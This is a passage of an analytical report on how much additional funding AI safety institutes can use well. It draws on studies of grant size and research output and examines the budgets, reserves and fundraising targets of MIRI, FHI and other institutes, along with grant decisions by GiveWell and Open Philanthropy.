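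The review covers mainly North American and biomedical research, and 10 of its 24 studies on funding and performance did not adjust for other differences between researchers. According to the review, grants can be too small as well as too large.

### Whether the money causes the output

Most of these studies compare different people, but a funder needs to know what more money would do for the same person. Bergstrom explained in *The Rule of 21, Part 2* (Calling Bullshit, 2017) that if funders are any good at choosing, better scientists get more money, so a curve drawn through data on many scientists mixes the effect of money with the effect of ability.

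Comparing scientists who have different budgets may not show what extra money would do for any one of them, because the better-funded scientists may also produce more per dollar. Suppose three scientists have $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000 a year, and receive 10, 50 and 81 citations. If each scientist's citations are proportional to their own funding, moving $100,000 from the third scientist to the second loses 27 citations and gains 25. A planner might still make that move, because the second $100,000 appears to add 40 citations and the third only 31. Doubling the first scientist's grant would produce 20 citations in total, rather than the second scientist's 50. Similarly, a funder who doubles the budget of a mediocre institute should not expect it to match an excellent one that is already twice its size.

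The better funders are at choosing, the more this distorts the studies. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in roughly the top fifth of applications. The scores were poor predictors of which of those grants would be most productive. This somewhat weakens Bergstrom's objection, at least for differences among good applicants. However, a scientist with several large grants has usually passed review several times, and reviewers may still be good at rejecting weak applications.

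Following the same researchers over time is one way around the problem. Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose grants grew from one four-year period to the next did not, on average, publish more. A researcher's output in the first period was the best predictor of their output in the second. The study included so few researchers that it could have missed a modest benefit, and some papers may have appeared after the study period ended. Still, the results suggest that much of the difference in scientists' productivity comes from something a larger grant doesn't change.

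*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) used a stronger design. NIH reviewers score each application, and officials usually fund the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. The study compared applicants who just missed the funding line with those who just made it. The two groups are probably about equally good, so a difference in their later output is likely to come from the grant. The study used applications from 1980 to 2000 and also made a simpler comparison that adjusted for each applicant's score and earlier publications.

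The standard research grants averaged $1.7 million. Winning one led to about one extra paper over the next five years, about 7 per cent more than the roughly 14 papers that unsuccessful applicants published. Both methods produced nearly the same estimate, although the comparison at the funding line was less precise.

Many unsuccessful applicants found other money, so the result does not show that a medical paper costs $1.7 million. About 24 per cent of those who missed the line eventually won the grant, often after revising the application, and the study allowed for this. Unsuccessful applicants' papers were also no less likely than successful applicants' papers to name at least one funder. The small effect may mean that extra research money achieves little, or only that one funder's refusal matters little when others are willing to pay. Jacob and Lefgren could not fully separate these explanations.

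The second explanation is a form of fungibility between funders, and it applies directly to AI safety institutes. Before awarding a grant, a funder could ask the institute's other funders what they would do without that grant.

Jacob and Lefgren also studied postdoctoral fellowships, which support researchers who have just finished their doctorates. A fellowship too led to about one extra paper in five years, but this was an increase of about 20 per cent, at a fraction of the cost. In 2003, the fellowships paid $35,000 to $50,000 a year for up to three years, and they were probably most recipients' main or only income. Money seems to have helped early-career researchers more than established scientists with other funding. This suggests that an institute may get better value from paying for a good newcomer's first position than from giving another grant to a senior researcher who already has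 several.

Other comparisons between successful and rejected applicants give similar results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) pooled six studies of medical researchers. Successful applicants went from 15.0 papers to 17.6 over periods of four or five years, and rejected applicants went from 11.3 to 12.9. The successful applicants gained about one more paper than the rejected ones, although they had been more productive to begin with.

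A funder that increases its total spending will give the extra money to applicants it would otherwise have rejected. Aagaard and colleagues describe a comparison that comes close to testing how well such applicants use it. In 2009, an economic stimulus act gave NIH extra money, and its heart, lung and blood institute spent some of it on 165 research grants outside its normal funding line. These grants were smaller than 458 grants inside the line, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, but had about the same citation impact per million dollars. The next tier of applications was apparently as good value as the tier above it, so average value was a fair guide to marginal value. It may be a poor guide in a field with few applicants, where the next tier could be much weaker.

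### Larger groups and larger institutions

Adding money to a research group usually means adding people. In *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) reviewed studies of group size and found that groups seem to need about five to eight members to work well. They found no conclusive evidence of economies of scale, and productivity may eventually decline as groups grow. A study of Norwegian microbiologists and a later one of British research units found no link between size and productivity. These numbers are rough because researchers usually infer who belongs to a group from who publishes together.

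The best argument for large grants is that they can fund work that small groups can't do. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) points out that some research needs telescopes, supercomputers or large databases. It also notes that a few scientists produce a large share of important results, and that past performance predicts later performance fairly well. However, the results of funding elite centres have been mixed. The review by Aagaard and colleagues includes a Japanese study in which large grants to such centres raised research output in four of eight fields. Another study, of 12 Scandinavian centres, found that groups that were already highly successful gained less than groups with less recognition.

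Some arguments for large grants are about stability rather than size. Supporters of large grants argue that secure, flexible money lets researchers attempt risky projects and attract good colleagues. A small grant can offer the same security if it lasts long enough and carries few conditions. An NIH scheme partly separates size from stability: according to Wahls, it gives researchers more stability and freedom if they agree to take no other money from the same NIH institute. The studies of grant size described here measure amounts of money, so they don't test whether size or stability matters more.

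Only a few studies look at whole institutions, and their findings conflict. *High cost of bias* (Wahls, 2018) compared American institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from NIH. Publication and citation productivity fell as funding rose, according to the abstract, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018). An older study by McAllister and Wagner, which Mongeon and colleagues cite, compared research spending and papers at American universities in 11 fields and found that the number of papers was roughly proportional to spending.

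Even the smallest institutions in Wahls's study received about as much as the whole budget of a small AI safety institute, and most were probably part of much larger organisations. A university with $440 million of grants is a collection of many separate laboratories, so its low productivity may be weak evidence of what happens when one institute grows from ten people to thirty.

Henk Moed and his colleagues found that, in the 1980s, the Flemish universities whose competitive funding grew fastest published fewer papers. They suggested that the money had attracted many young scientists, and that senior scientists spent time supervising them instead of doing their own research. This is what we would expect from Penrose's argument about managers. The fall may have been temporary.

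### How far the results apply to AI safety institutes

Grants pay for only part of the cost of university research. The Canadian grants covered supplies, students' pay and fieldwork, while universities and other funders covered much of the rest. Comparing output with grants alone therefore makes returns look lower than they are. Suppose a professor has a grant of $50,000 a year and her university spends another $200,000 on her salary, laboratory and administration. A second $50,000 doubles the grant but raises the total cost of her research by only 20 per cent. If her output is exactly proportional to the total cost, it also rises by 20 per cent, and a study of grants will report a slope of 0.26. The slope for papers by all of Quebec's health researchers was 0.25.

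An independent institute pays for all of these things from its own budget. When that budget doubles, the institute can double its offices and senior salaries as well as its junior staff. The slopes from university grants are therefore probably too low for an institute's whole budget, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what each university spent. The American figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. Wahls notes that each dollar spent directly on a project comes with about 50 cents for the university's overheads, so a threshold of $400,000 in total costs is about $267,000 in direct costs.

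The thresholds themselves shouldn't be converted into AI safety budgets. Smoothed curves for Quebec's researchers begin to flatten at about C$50,000 a year, which would pay for supplies and perhaps a student or two. At an institute where each researcher costs $250,000, the same sum would pay for a few weeks of one person's time. The studies are even less informative about money for computing. Spending $2 million on experiments with large models is in some ways more like buying telescope time for an astronomer than funding another student for a biologist, but Mongeon and colleagues left out grants for infrastructure, and Fortin and Currie recorded only whether a researcher had received one.

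The results are more useful for deciding how to organise a budget. The returns on a professor's grants fall partly because money can't buy more of her attention. Each research leader at an institute has the same limit, but the institute can hire more leaders. An institute of thirty people could have five teams of six, which is within the range that seems to work for research groups. The evidence gives good reason to avoid having one famous researcher supervise the other 29. Two institutes with the same budget could therefore have very different returns.

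It is also difficult to judge research by its papers and citations. NIH asked researchers for better ideas in *How Would You Measure and Reward Scientific Impact and Replicable Research Practices?* (June 2026). SPARC, which campaigns for open research, replied in its *Response to Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) that the agency should stop using measures that correlate poorly with quality or impact. Papers and citations are even less suitable for judging AI safety research, because a widely cited paper may make AI systems more capable without making them safer, and a test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model may never become a paper.

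It isn't clear which way counting papers and citations biases the results. Fortin and Currie think the number of students a researcher trains probably tracks funding closely. If so, counting papers misses a benefit of large grants, and returns fall more slowly than the studies suggest. Aagaard and colleagues suspect the opposite, because they expect spreading money widely to produce new and varied ideas, which citation measures may undervalue. In AI safety, the answer probably depends on what an institute is for. Training matters a great deal at an institute that prepares researchers for jobs elsewhere, and variety matters more when nobody knows which approach to a problem will work.

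A funder can still use the studies when an institute asks for money to grow. Suppose an institute has 12 staff, including two research leaders, and wants to reach 30. The poor returns on very large university grants are weak evidence against hiring three more leaders and building teams around them. They are much stronger evidence against hiring 18 junior researchers for the two existing leaders to supervise.

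## What organisations' own budgets show

Studies of university grants give a funder a rough idea of how returns might fall as an institute grows. To judge a particular institute, the funder also needs to know how much it spends, how much it has in reserve and what it would do with more money. Most of that information comes from the institute's own tax filings, accounts and appeals to donors.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has published enough that outsiders can trace its plans over more than a decade. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and mostly did technical research on AI safety until about 2022. It now mainly warns governments and the public about AI systems much more capable than people.

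### Reading the tax filings

American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, each year. In 2011, a prospective donor to the Singularity Institute copied the figures from its returns into a spreadsheet. The institute had run a surplus every year except 2008 and depended on a few large donors. Three people gave $323,000 between them in 2007. The donor had expected it to lose money and rely on many small gifts. The institute's assets would not have covered a year's spending, so the donor suggested building up a year's reserve, and decided to give more.

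The returns needed some interpretation. They listed the 2009 pay of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, as $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had counted a month of his 2010 salary in 2009. The institute also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, which partly explained its low balance. The donor, working in 2011, did not have the 2010 return. One reader would have preferred more analysis of whether the institute's work was useful. Tax returns can't settle that, and they don't show what an organisation would do with more money.

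### The Future of Humanity Institute's answers

In 2012, *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* reported that the institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, had seven full-time researchers, its most ever. Over the past year, it had been unable to employ several others it wanted. Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, said in the comments that more money would pay for extra staff and longer contracts, and would free researchers from writing grant applications and following the conditions of existing grants. FHI had far more good applicants than places, and Armstrong named the philosopher Nick Beckstead as a possible hire.

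Armstrong did not know how much money FHI was expecting, and he did not say how much more it could use. Two years later Beckstead, who by then worked at FHI, asked the manager who ran much of its daily business for amounts. Beckstead (2014) recorded the answers in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* and warned readers that he might have been too lenient towards his own employer. FHI spent about £700,000 a year and had £100,000 in reserve, enough for about seven weeks. Two projects supplied more than 80 per cent of its income, and both would end within two years.

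Ó hÉigeartaigh described what FHI might do with three sums:

- With about £60,000, it would offer prizes for students' theses, fly in journalists, and add to the reserve that paid researchers between grants.
- With about £600,000, it would hire a project manager and other support staff, extend some researchers' contracts, and recruit in new areas such as synthetic biology. It would also pay its director, Nick Bostrom, whose funding was about to end.
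- With about £3 million, it would study particular risks in depth, bring in senior visitors, and set up a joint programme with another institute.

A researcher cost about £77,000 a year, including travel and a share of support costs, so £600,000 would have paid for nearly eight researcher-years. But some of that money would only have replaced grants that were running out. If other funders later renewed those grants, FHI's room for more funding would be smaller than the list suggests.

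The best evidence that FHI lacked money came from its recent hiring. About eighteen months earlier, it had advertised a post and found four highly qualified applicants, but could pay only one. It hired another a year later, and a third soon joined a different project that Ó hÉigeartaigh considered valuable. He estimated that FHI had lost a few years of research in total. The net loss is that research minus the value of what the rejected applicants did instead.

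Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that finding suitable people would become a bigger problem if FHI suddenly received about £2 million, nearly three times what it spent in a year, though he believed a more systematic search would solve it. This is only one manager's guess, but it gives a funder some idea of how much money the institute could use well, which a list of unfunded projects does not.

### MIRI's schedule for 2015

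In summer 2015, MIRI published a plan for each of five fundraising targets (MIRI, 2015). It had three researchers, and two more were about to start.

| Amount raised | What MIRI planned to do |
| --- | --- |
| $250,000 | Keep a twelve-month runway and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to about ten researchers, and start side projects in a branch of mathematics and computer science called type theory |
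| $1.5 million | Recruit top mathematicians from around the world, offer better pay, and grow as fast as it could sustain |
| $3 million | Strengthen its operations, experiment with how to organise research, hold conferences, and begin to extend its runway |
| $6 million | Start separate research teams with very different approaches to AI safety |

This is a scenario analysis like VillageReach's, and it gives some clues about how returns change with funding. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) explained that MIRI could not soon grow beyond about ten researchers without recruiting much harder. So beyond $500,000, each additional researcher would probably cost more, because MIRI would have to search more widely and pay better. A donor who mainly wanted more of MIRI's existing research had reason to value the first $500,000 above the next $1 million. Returns might have risen again at $6 million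 if a second team found a better approach, but a donor would have had to judge that team before it existed.

The targets also included money that MIRI intended to keep. If a researcher costs $125,000 a year, an institute with a twelve-month runway needs $250,000 to hire one without shortening it, half for the first year's costs and half for reserves. With a two-year runway, the same hire takes $375,000. One institute can therefore request 50% more than another to add a researcher, even if both pay the same salary.

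Soares (2015), writing as MIRI's executive director, reported that the campaign had raised $631,957 from 263 donors. That met the first two targets, and MIRI adopted its faster growth plan (*2015 in review*, 2016). By the start of 2016 it had six full-time researchers and still hoped to reach about ten.

In its winter appeal, MIRI (2015) planned to spend $1.825 million a year. Its income in 2015 had been about $1.3 million, above its recent average of $1 million, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). It expected to need close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. One good campaign had let MIRI start hiring, but it would need a lasting increase in income to keep the new staff. The next campaign, in 2016, raised $589,248 of its $750,000 goal. Later gifts made up the difference, and MIRI still described itself as fairly funding-constrained.

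### How MIRI calculated its later targets

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set fundraising targets of $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million. It wanted to add about ten research staff in two years, which would raise its budget from $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It also wanted a runway of a year and a half. Its reserves and a grant Open Philanthropy had already promised would leave it with about nine months' runway at the start of 2019. It assumed that this campaign would bring in a third of the other donations it received before the start of 2019.

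These figures nearly reproduce the $850,000 target, which was meant to cover the whole two-year plan. Eighteen months at $3.5 million a year is $5.25 million, and nine months is about $2.63 million. The difference is also about $2.63 million, and a third of that is $875,000.

Until then MIRI had based its targets on a one-year runway. Under the old rule, the same calculation gives a target of about $290,000. Six extra months of reserves roughly tripled what MIRI needed to raise, although the planned number of researchers stayed the same. A donor who saw only the target could easily have thought the increase was for new research.

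MIRI said that each good research hire would be worth about as much as the one before. It also told regular supporters that, because its reserves were healthier than before, that year might be a better one than usual to fund other projects, though it knew of nowhere else where additional money would do more good. Donors still gave enough to exceed all three of its fundraising targets.

By November 2018, MIRI had made two of the ten planned hires, but it expected to spend $3.5 million that year, the amount it had originally forecast for 2019 (MIRI 2018). It had used unexpected donations to recruit more widely, and took this as a sign that it could spend such money well. The hiring figures only partly support that view, because spending had grown much faster than the research staff, although MIRI had promising candidates and another year to make the remaining hires.

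For 2018, MIRI chose the simpler rule of raising each year what it would need to spend the next. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or at most $5.5 million, and had already raised about $4.3 million. Its two targets were therefore $500,000 more to cover the likely budget and $1.2 million more to cover the highest one. MIRI already had about a year and a half of reserves, so it did not ask for money to increase them.

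### The $6 million request of 2025

Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. It considered holding one in 2024, but expected to end that year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. A staff member told donors they could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper request. MIRI was unsure whether the donors who had funded its technical research would also support its new work.

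A year later, MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million. It aims to hold at least two years' spending in reserve, and its central estimate of spending in 2026 was $8 million, so it wanted reserves of $16 million. It expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025. Raising a more ambitious $10 million would have brought its reserves to $20 million, enough for two years at the $10 million a year it might spend if it grew quickly.

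Most of the $6 million MIRI sought was for reserves. It could have carried out its $8 million plan for 2026 without raising anything, but would then have had only enough left for three months. MIRI estimated its 2025 spending at about $7.1 million, so two years at that level would have required $14.2 million. On that basis, $4.2 million of the request would have restored a two-year reserve at 2025 spending, and the other $1.8 million would have supported two years of growth.

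MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that the organisation's reserves had "roughly tripled".

All of these gifts plus the expected $10 million come to about $26 million. The audited accounts point to a similar amount. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* puts its year-end financial assets at $12.1 million. The two later gifts bring that to $25 million, and the accounts had not yet recorded at least $1.1 million of the campaign's proceeds.

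The following table starts from $26 million and shows how far MIRI would be above or below its own two-year rule. It assumes steady spending, no further donations and no change in the value of its investments.

| | Spending $8M a year | Spending $10M a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve required | $16M | $20M |
| Start of 2026, counting the gifts | $10M above | $6M above |
| After nine months | $4M above | $1.5M below |
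| End of 2026 | $2M above | $4M below |

MIRI would not need to raise money until about April 2027 on its central budget, but would fall below its target in August 2026 on the higher one. By its own rule, it could therefore end 2026 with either no room for more funding or room for $4 million.

Using a reserve rule to measure room for more funding is also somewhat circular. MIRI said the gifts would let it hire more confidently, which would raise its budget, and a higher budget requires a larger reserve. An institute using this method could keep finding room for more money as long as it kept growing. Before filling the gap in the right-hand column, a donor should ask what the additional $2 million a year would pay for and whether that work is above the bar.

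### Requests from other institutes

Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people, distinguished more clearly between money to continue and money to expand. It had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $2.4 million to continue on that budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

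The institute's basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, and its larger one was $5.1 million for about 16. Each additional person would therefore cost about $325,000 a year, close to the existing average. Over eighteen months, the larger budget would cost $1.5 million more than the basic one, which is the difference between the two requests. The first $2.4 million would extend the institute's runway by about six months, and the next $1.5 million would pay for growth.

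When Forethought made the request, it was interviewing applicants and expected to hire at least three researchers. Its director thought it might soon want to hire more people than it could pay. That is a good reason to expect a donation to lead quickly to a hire, though Forethought had not finished interviewing and was not certain it would run short of money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works on worst-case outcomes such as conflict between powerful AI systems. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for a single sum of $400,000 to cover both expansion in 2026 and twelve months of reserves. CLR wanted to hire three to five people and pay for computing. Even if each person cost only $100,000 a year, hiring three and holding a year's reserve for them would take $600,000. CLR must therefore have been counting on other income, or expecting to hire fewer people without it. The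 counter on its donation page at one point showed $20,012, or 5 per cent of the goal (CLR, 2025), but it may have left out gifts made through other websites.

Several other groups asked donors for money to grow in 2026. Palisade Research (2025), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, had about seven months of runway in December 2025. It had been promised up to $1.133 million in matching grants. If donors gave enough to claim all of it, the resulting $2.27 million would keep Palisade running through 2026 and help it hire four to seven people. Palisade did not say in its appeal how much of the money was for each purpose.

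The AI Policy Institute, which runs polls and public education on AI, had spent $1.12 million from its charitable funds in 2025 and held about $1.8 million, enough to last nineteen months at that rate. Its basic budget for 2026 was $3.87 million, at which the same money would last less than six months. A donor who heard only the six-month figure might think the institute was in trouble. The more important question is whether it could spend three and a half times as much in a year without its work getting worse.

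An organisation with a long runway may also have room for more funding. ALTER (2026), an Israeli group that works mainly on AI policy, expected its basic budget to be covered until the end of 2028, subject to final agreement on some grants. It still wanted money for more staff to work on international AI policy and on the overlap between AI and biology.

Apart Research clearly needed cash more urgently than ALTER. It sought $954,800 to keep eight people employed for about a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, it would reduce the budget if it raised less, and $500,000 would last about six months. This urgency shows only that a gift would change what happens next. A donor still has to decide whether another year of Apart's work is worth $954,800, and whether its staff would do something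 equally useful elsewhere if it closed.

### The case for and against long reserves

Small reserves can be very useful. FHI had used part of its reserve to keep two researchers employed between grants, and Ó hÉigeartaigh said such gaps were common. Without that money, it might have lost trained people over a few months' pay. A few months of reserves also gives an institute time to look for new donors, or to close a project properly and help its staff find other jobs.

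MIRI says that holding much more lets it hire with greater confidence, start projects that take years, and fit fundraising around its other work. In 2024, when it ran no campaign, it reported spending only $22,430 on fundraising, out of about $6.5 million in total. Reserves also help when donors have less to give. MIRI has often received large gifts from cryptocurrency holders, and it thought that falling prices late in 2025 might have reduced donations.

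Its reserves also helped MIRI to change direction. It began cutting back its technical research in late 2020 and moved towards public communication and policy in 2023. Earlier donors had given enough that it didn't need a new fundraising campaign in between. An institute that decides its research isn't working should be able to stop, which is easier if it doesn't have to persuade new funders first. But some of those donors may have wanted to pay for technical research, and larger reserves also let an institute follow a bad strategy for longer before anyone outside can object.

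The main argument against a long reserve is that the money could be used now. If MIRI keeps to its two-year rule and its income holds up, it never spends the reserve. A gift to the reserve then helps only by making the institute willing to hire or plan differently. A donor could often provide much of that benefit by promising to cover a specified shortfall, while keeping the money free for other uses in the meantime. But the donor could run short of money, lose patience or change their mind, leaving the institute without that money for salaries.

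MIRI believes that the next few years may be an unusually important opportunity, which is a reason to spend sooner. Anyone who agrees should want a convincing explanation of why holding $16 million in reserve is better than, say, holding $10 million and spending the other $6 million on more work. MIRI could fairly reply that good people are less likely to take a job that might end within a year. That argument is strong for the first twelve months of reserves but weaker for the second twelve, since many research jobs and grants last a year or less.

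Reserves can also shrink because investments lose value. At the end of 2025, MIRI had $9.3 million in shares and $2.2 million in cash. Its investments earned $1.8 million that year, but a 30 per cent fall in share prices would have cost it $2.8 million, or more than four months' spending. If the same fall also reduced donors' wealth, MIRI would need its reserve just when it had shrunk. It makes sense to keep at least the first year of reserves in cash or something similarly safe.

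A reserve of six to twelve months seems easy to justify for most small institutes. Whether a larger one is justified depends on how irregular an institute's income is and how long it would take to replace its largest donor. A two-year reserve is within the limit that CharityWatch considers reasonable, but the last few million dollars of it may still not be the best use of a donor's money.

### Checking plans against later spending

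MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and full audits for every year since. Comparing these with MIRI's fundraising appeals shows how well it has predicted its own spending. The forecast for 2020 comes from MIRI (2019).

| Year | MIRI's forecast | Actual spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $1.83M | $1.73M |
| 2017 | $2.1M to $2.5M | $2.1M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | about $3.5M |
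| 2019 | $4.8M | about $6M |
| 2020 | $6.8M | $7.7M |
| 2024 | $5.6M | $6.5M |
| 2025 | $6.5M to $7M | $7.7M |

MIRI spent more than it forecast in all five of the listed years from 2018 onwards. In 2018 it received more than it expected, so the higher spending was partly a choice. Its 2024 forecast was almost $900,000 too low, even though MIRI made it near the end of that year. Part of the difference may come from accounting methods, since audited accounts include costs such as depreciation on furniture. Even so, if spending runs 16 per cent above forecast, a two-year reserve lasts less than 21 months.

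At the end of 2024, MIRI thought its spending in 2025 would depend mostly on how many people it hired. Its accounts show that salaries fell by 10 per cent, from $4.3 million to $3.9 million. Payments to outside contractors roughly doubled to $1.5 million, and advertising rose from $250 to $350,000. MIRI published a book that year and promoted it heavily. That may have been an excellent use of money, but a donor might have expected MIRI to hire more staff.

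MIRI planned to spend about $5.4 million on staff in 2026, about $0.9 million more than the $4.5 million it spent on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes in 2025. That increase is within the $0.6 million to $1 million it set aside for new people. Anyone can compare the plan with actual spending once MIRI publishes its 2026 accounts, which it doesn't expect to do until late 2027. Donors who want to know sooner could ask for a short yearly statement of planned and actual income, spending and hires, with reasons for any large differences.

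This comparison is easiest when a plan describes particular posts. FHI named Beckstead as a possible hire in 2012, and two years later anyone could see that he worked there. A plan to "expand our research" gives an outsider much less to check. An institute shouldn't have to publish applicants' names, but it could tell a funder in confidence whom it wants to hire, what they would do, and what happened to the people it couldn't afford last time.

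None of these checks shows whether the work was valuable. Forethought's director called the institute a "high variance bet" and said it was unclear how to make even a rough estimate of what its work was worth. At most small institutes, a few large funders have to judge the work itself.

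## What funders' decisions show

A large funder can interview an institute's staff and ask specialists to judge its research, which few small donors can do. Its decisions are therefore useful evidence of whether an institute could use more money well. But the size of a grant also depends on the funder's other options, its staff's time, and the share of an institute's budget it is willing to pay, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the institute has no good use for the money.

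### The case against the Singularity Institute

GiveWell (2010) thought that advanced AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, but did not consider the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) a strong opportunity for donors. The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that its costs were around $500,000 a year and its income over the past year was $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They liked to have a slight surplus in case they met somebody they wanted to hire. In another interview for GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn said the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, though he wanted it to think about how more money could expand its search for answers. Any room for more funding therefore depended on work the institute had not yet started.

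Holden Karnofsky set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He doubted that the institute's plan for designing a safe AI would reduce the danger much. He also had a poor impression of its general competence, because it had few impressive endorsements and had not tested itself by attempting something outsiders would recognise as an achievement. It also seemed to spend most of its time on things other than its stated research. Karnofsky gave the competence of its people a lot of weight because the institute was not repeating work that had succeeded before.

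Karnofsky argued that the institute's own mission would probably benefit if donors withheld their money. Donors who cared about the cause could instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they can recommend grants later. He did not claim that the institute would leave extra money unspent. In effect, he thought a dollar would do more good if a donor saved it than if the institute spent it now.

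Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, answered in July with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He accepted many of the criticisms of its past management and said he was already dealing with them. But he thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a replacement, which would have to find its own donors and staff and relearn the same lessons at great expense. He also pointed out that a charity running a donor-advised fund doesn't have to follow the donor's wishes, though it often does.

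Muehlhauser blamed the shortage of research on the institute's size. He argued that a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, so the institute had mostly tried to attract supporters instead. If he was right, its returns to funding were S-shaped, and what it had done with $500,000 a year was poor evidence of what it could do with $3 million. But any weak organisation can make the same argument. A donor could test it only by first funding much of the team, or by looking for signs of progress that did not depend on money.

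The most useful evidence came from a disagreement between the institute's leaders in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's recent improvements had required more money than it had in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that this was not obvious to him. He said many of the changes had cost very little, and he had solved most problems by reading what experts advised, consulting people who had solved them before, and doing what they said. Yudkowsky then explained that money had kept the institute going until it found somebody who could run it, and had let it take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser well before anyone knew he would become director. He did not blame its earlier difficulties on a lack of money.

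On that account, the institute needed enough money to survive while it looked for a good manager, but a much larger budget would probably have achieved little until it found one. A donor considering a badly run institute could ask which of its promised improvements cost money.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Karnofsky's review was part of GiveWell Labs, a project that later became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants for MIRI's general support, worth $14.6 million in total.

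| Year | Grant | Main reasons for the amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research, and a wish not to seem to endorse it |
| 2017 | $3.75M over three years | A very positive outside review, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2.65M over two years | A committee's pooled judgements |
| 2020 | $7.70M | A committee's pooled judgements |

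In 2016, Open Philanthropy was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was as valuable as other research on AI safety, and found the technical quality of its work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy had also made few grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made several more grants, which reduced that worry. It had also received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, from a machine learning researcher whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

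Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had better reason to think the research might prove extremely valuable. It raised its support from $500,000 to an average of $1.25 million a year. MIRI's spending had grown much less, from $1.73 million in 2016 to $2.1 million in 2017, and neither of the main reasons for the increased support concerned how much money MIRI could use. The 2016 grant was therefore a very poor estimate of MIRI's room for more funding.

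Open Philanthropy also aimed, from 2017, to fund about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI then grew faster than it had forecast. If we spread the 2017 grant evenly over three years from the start of 2018, it covered 36 per cent of MIRI's spending in 2018 and 21 per cent in 2019. Adding half of the 2019 grant raises the 2019 figure to 43 per cent. The extra money may therefore partly reflect the growth of MIRI's budget, which other donors had helped to fund.

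Open Philanthropy's official explanation was different. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the funder's view of the case for and against MIRI had hardly changed, and its committee for effective altruism support set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was about as large as MIRI's total spending that year.

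Pooling committee members' judgments makes a funding decision less dependent on one person but harder for outsiders to interpret. Suppose a committee's three members would give an institute $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, and they settle on the average of $3 million. The first member may think little of the research, while the second may admire it but want other donors to pay half, and nobody can tell this from the final figure.

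A funder's policy on its share of a budget also changes what other donors' gifts achieve. Suppose a funder always pays half of an institute's budget, and other donors give $1 million. If a new donor adds $200,000, the funder adds the same amount and the budget rises by $400,000. If the funder instead decides how large the whole budget should be and pays whatever other donors don't, the new gift replaces $200,000 of the funder's money and the budget stays the same. Open Philanthropy described its half share as an aim, so a donor in 2017 would have needed to ask how strictly Open Philanthropy meant to follow it.

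The later grants are a good reason to check the date of any funder's verdict, especially if the institute has since changed its director or its research. They don't prove that GiveWell was wrong to turn donors away in 2010 or 2012, because the institute had new managers by 2016 and Open Philanthropy still doubted its research.

### A grant for reserves

A funder may also give an institute money that the institute isn't expected to spend soon. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of £1.62 million (just under $2 million) to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI planned to put £1 million of it into unrestricted reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. It was spending about £1 million a year and had £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, so the grant would increase its reserves from about four months' spending to about sixteen.

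Most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. With a larger reserve, FHI could make job offers without waiting to hear about a grant application, and promise to keep paying existing staff between grants. Open Philanthropy thought FHI could do much less of this with £327,000.

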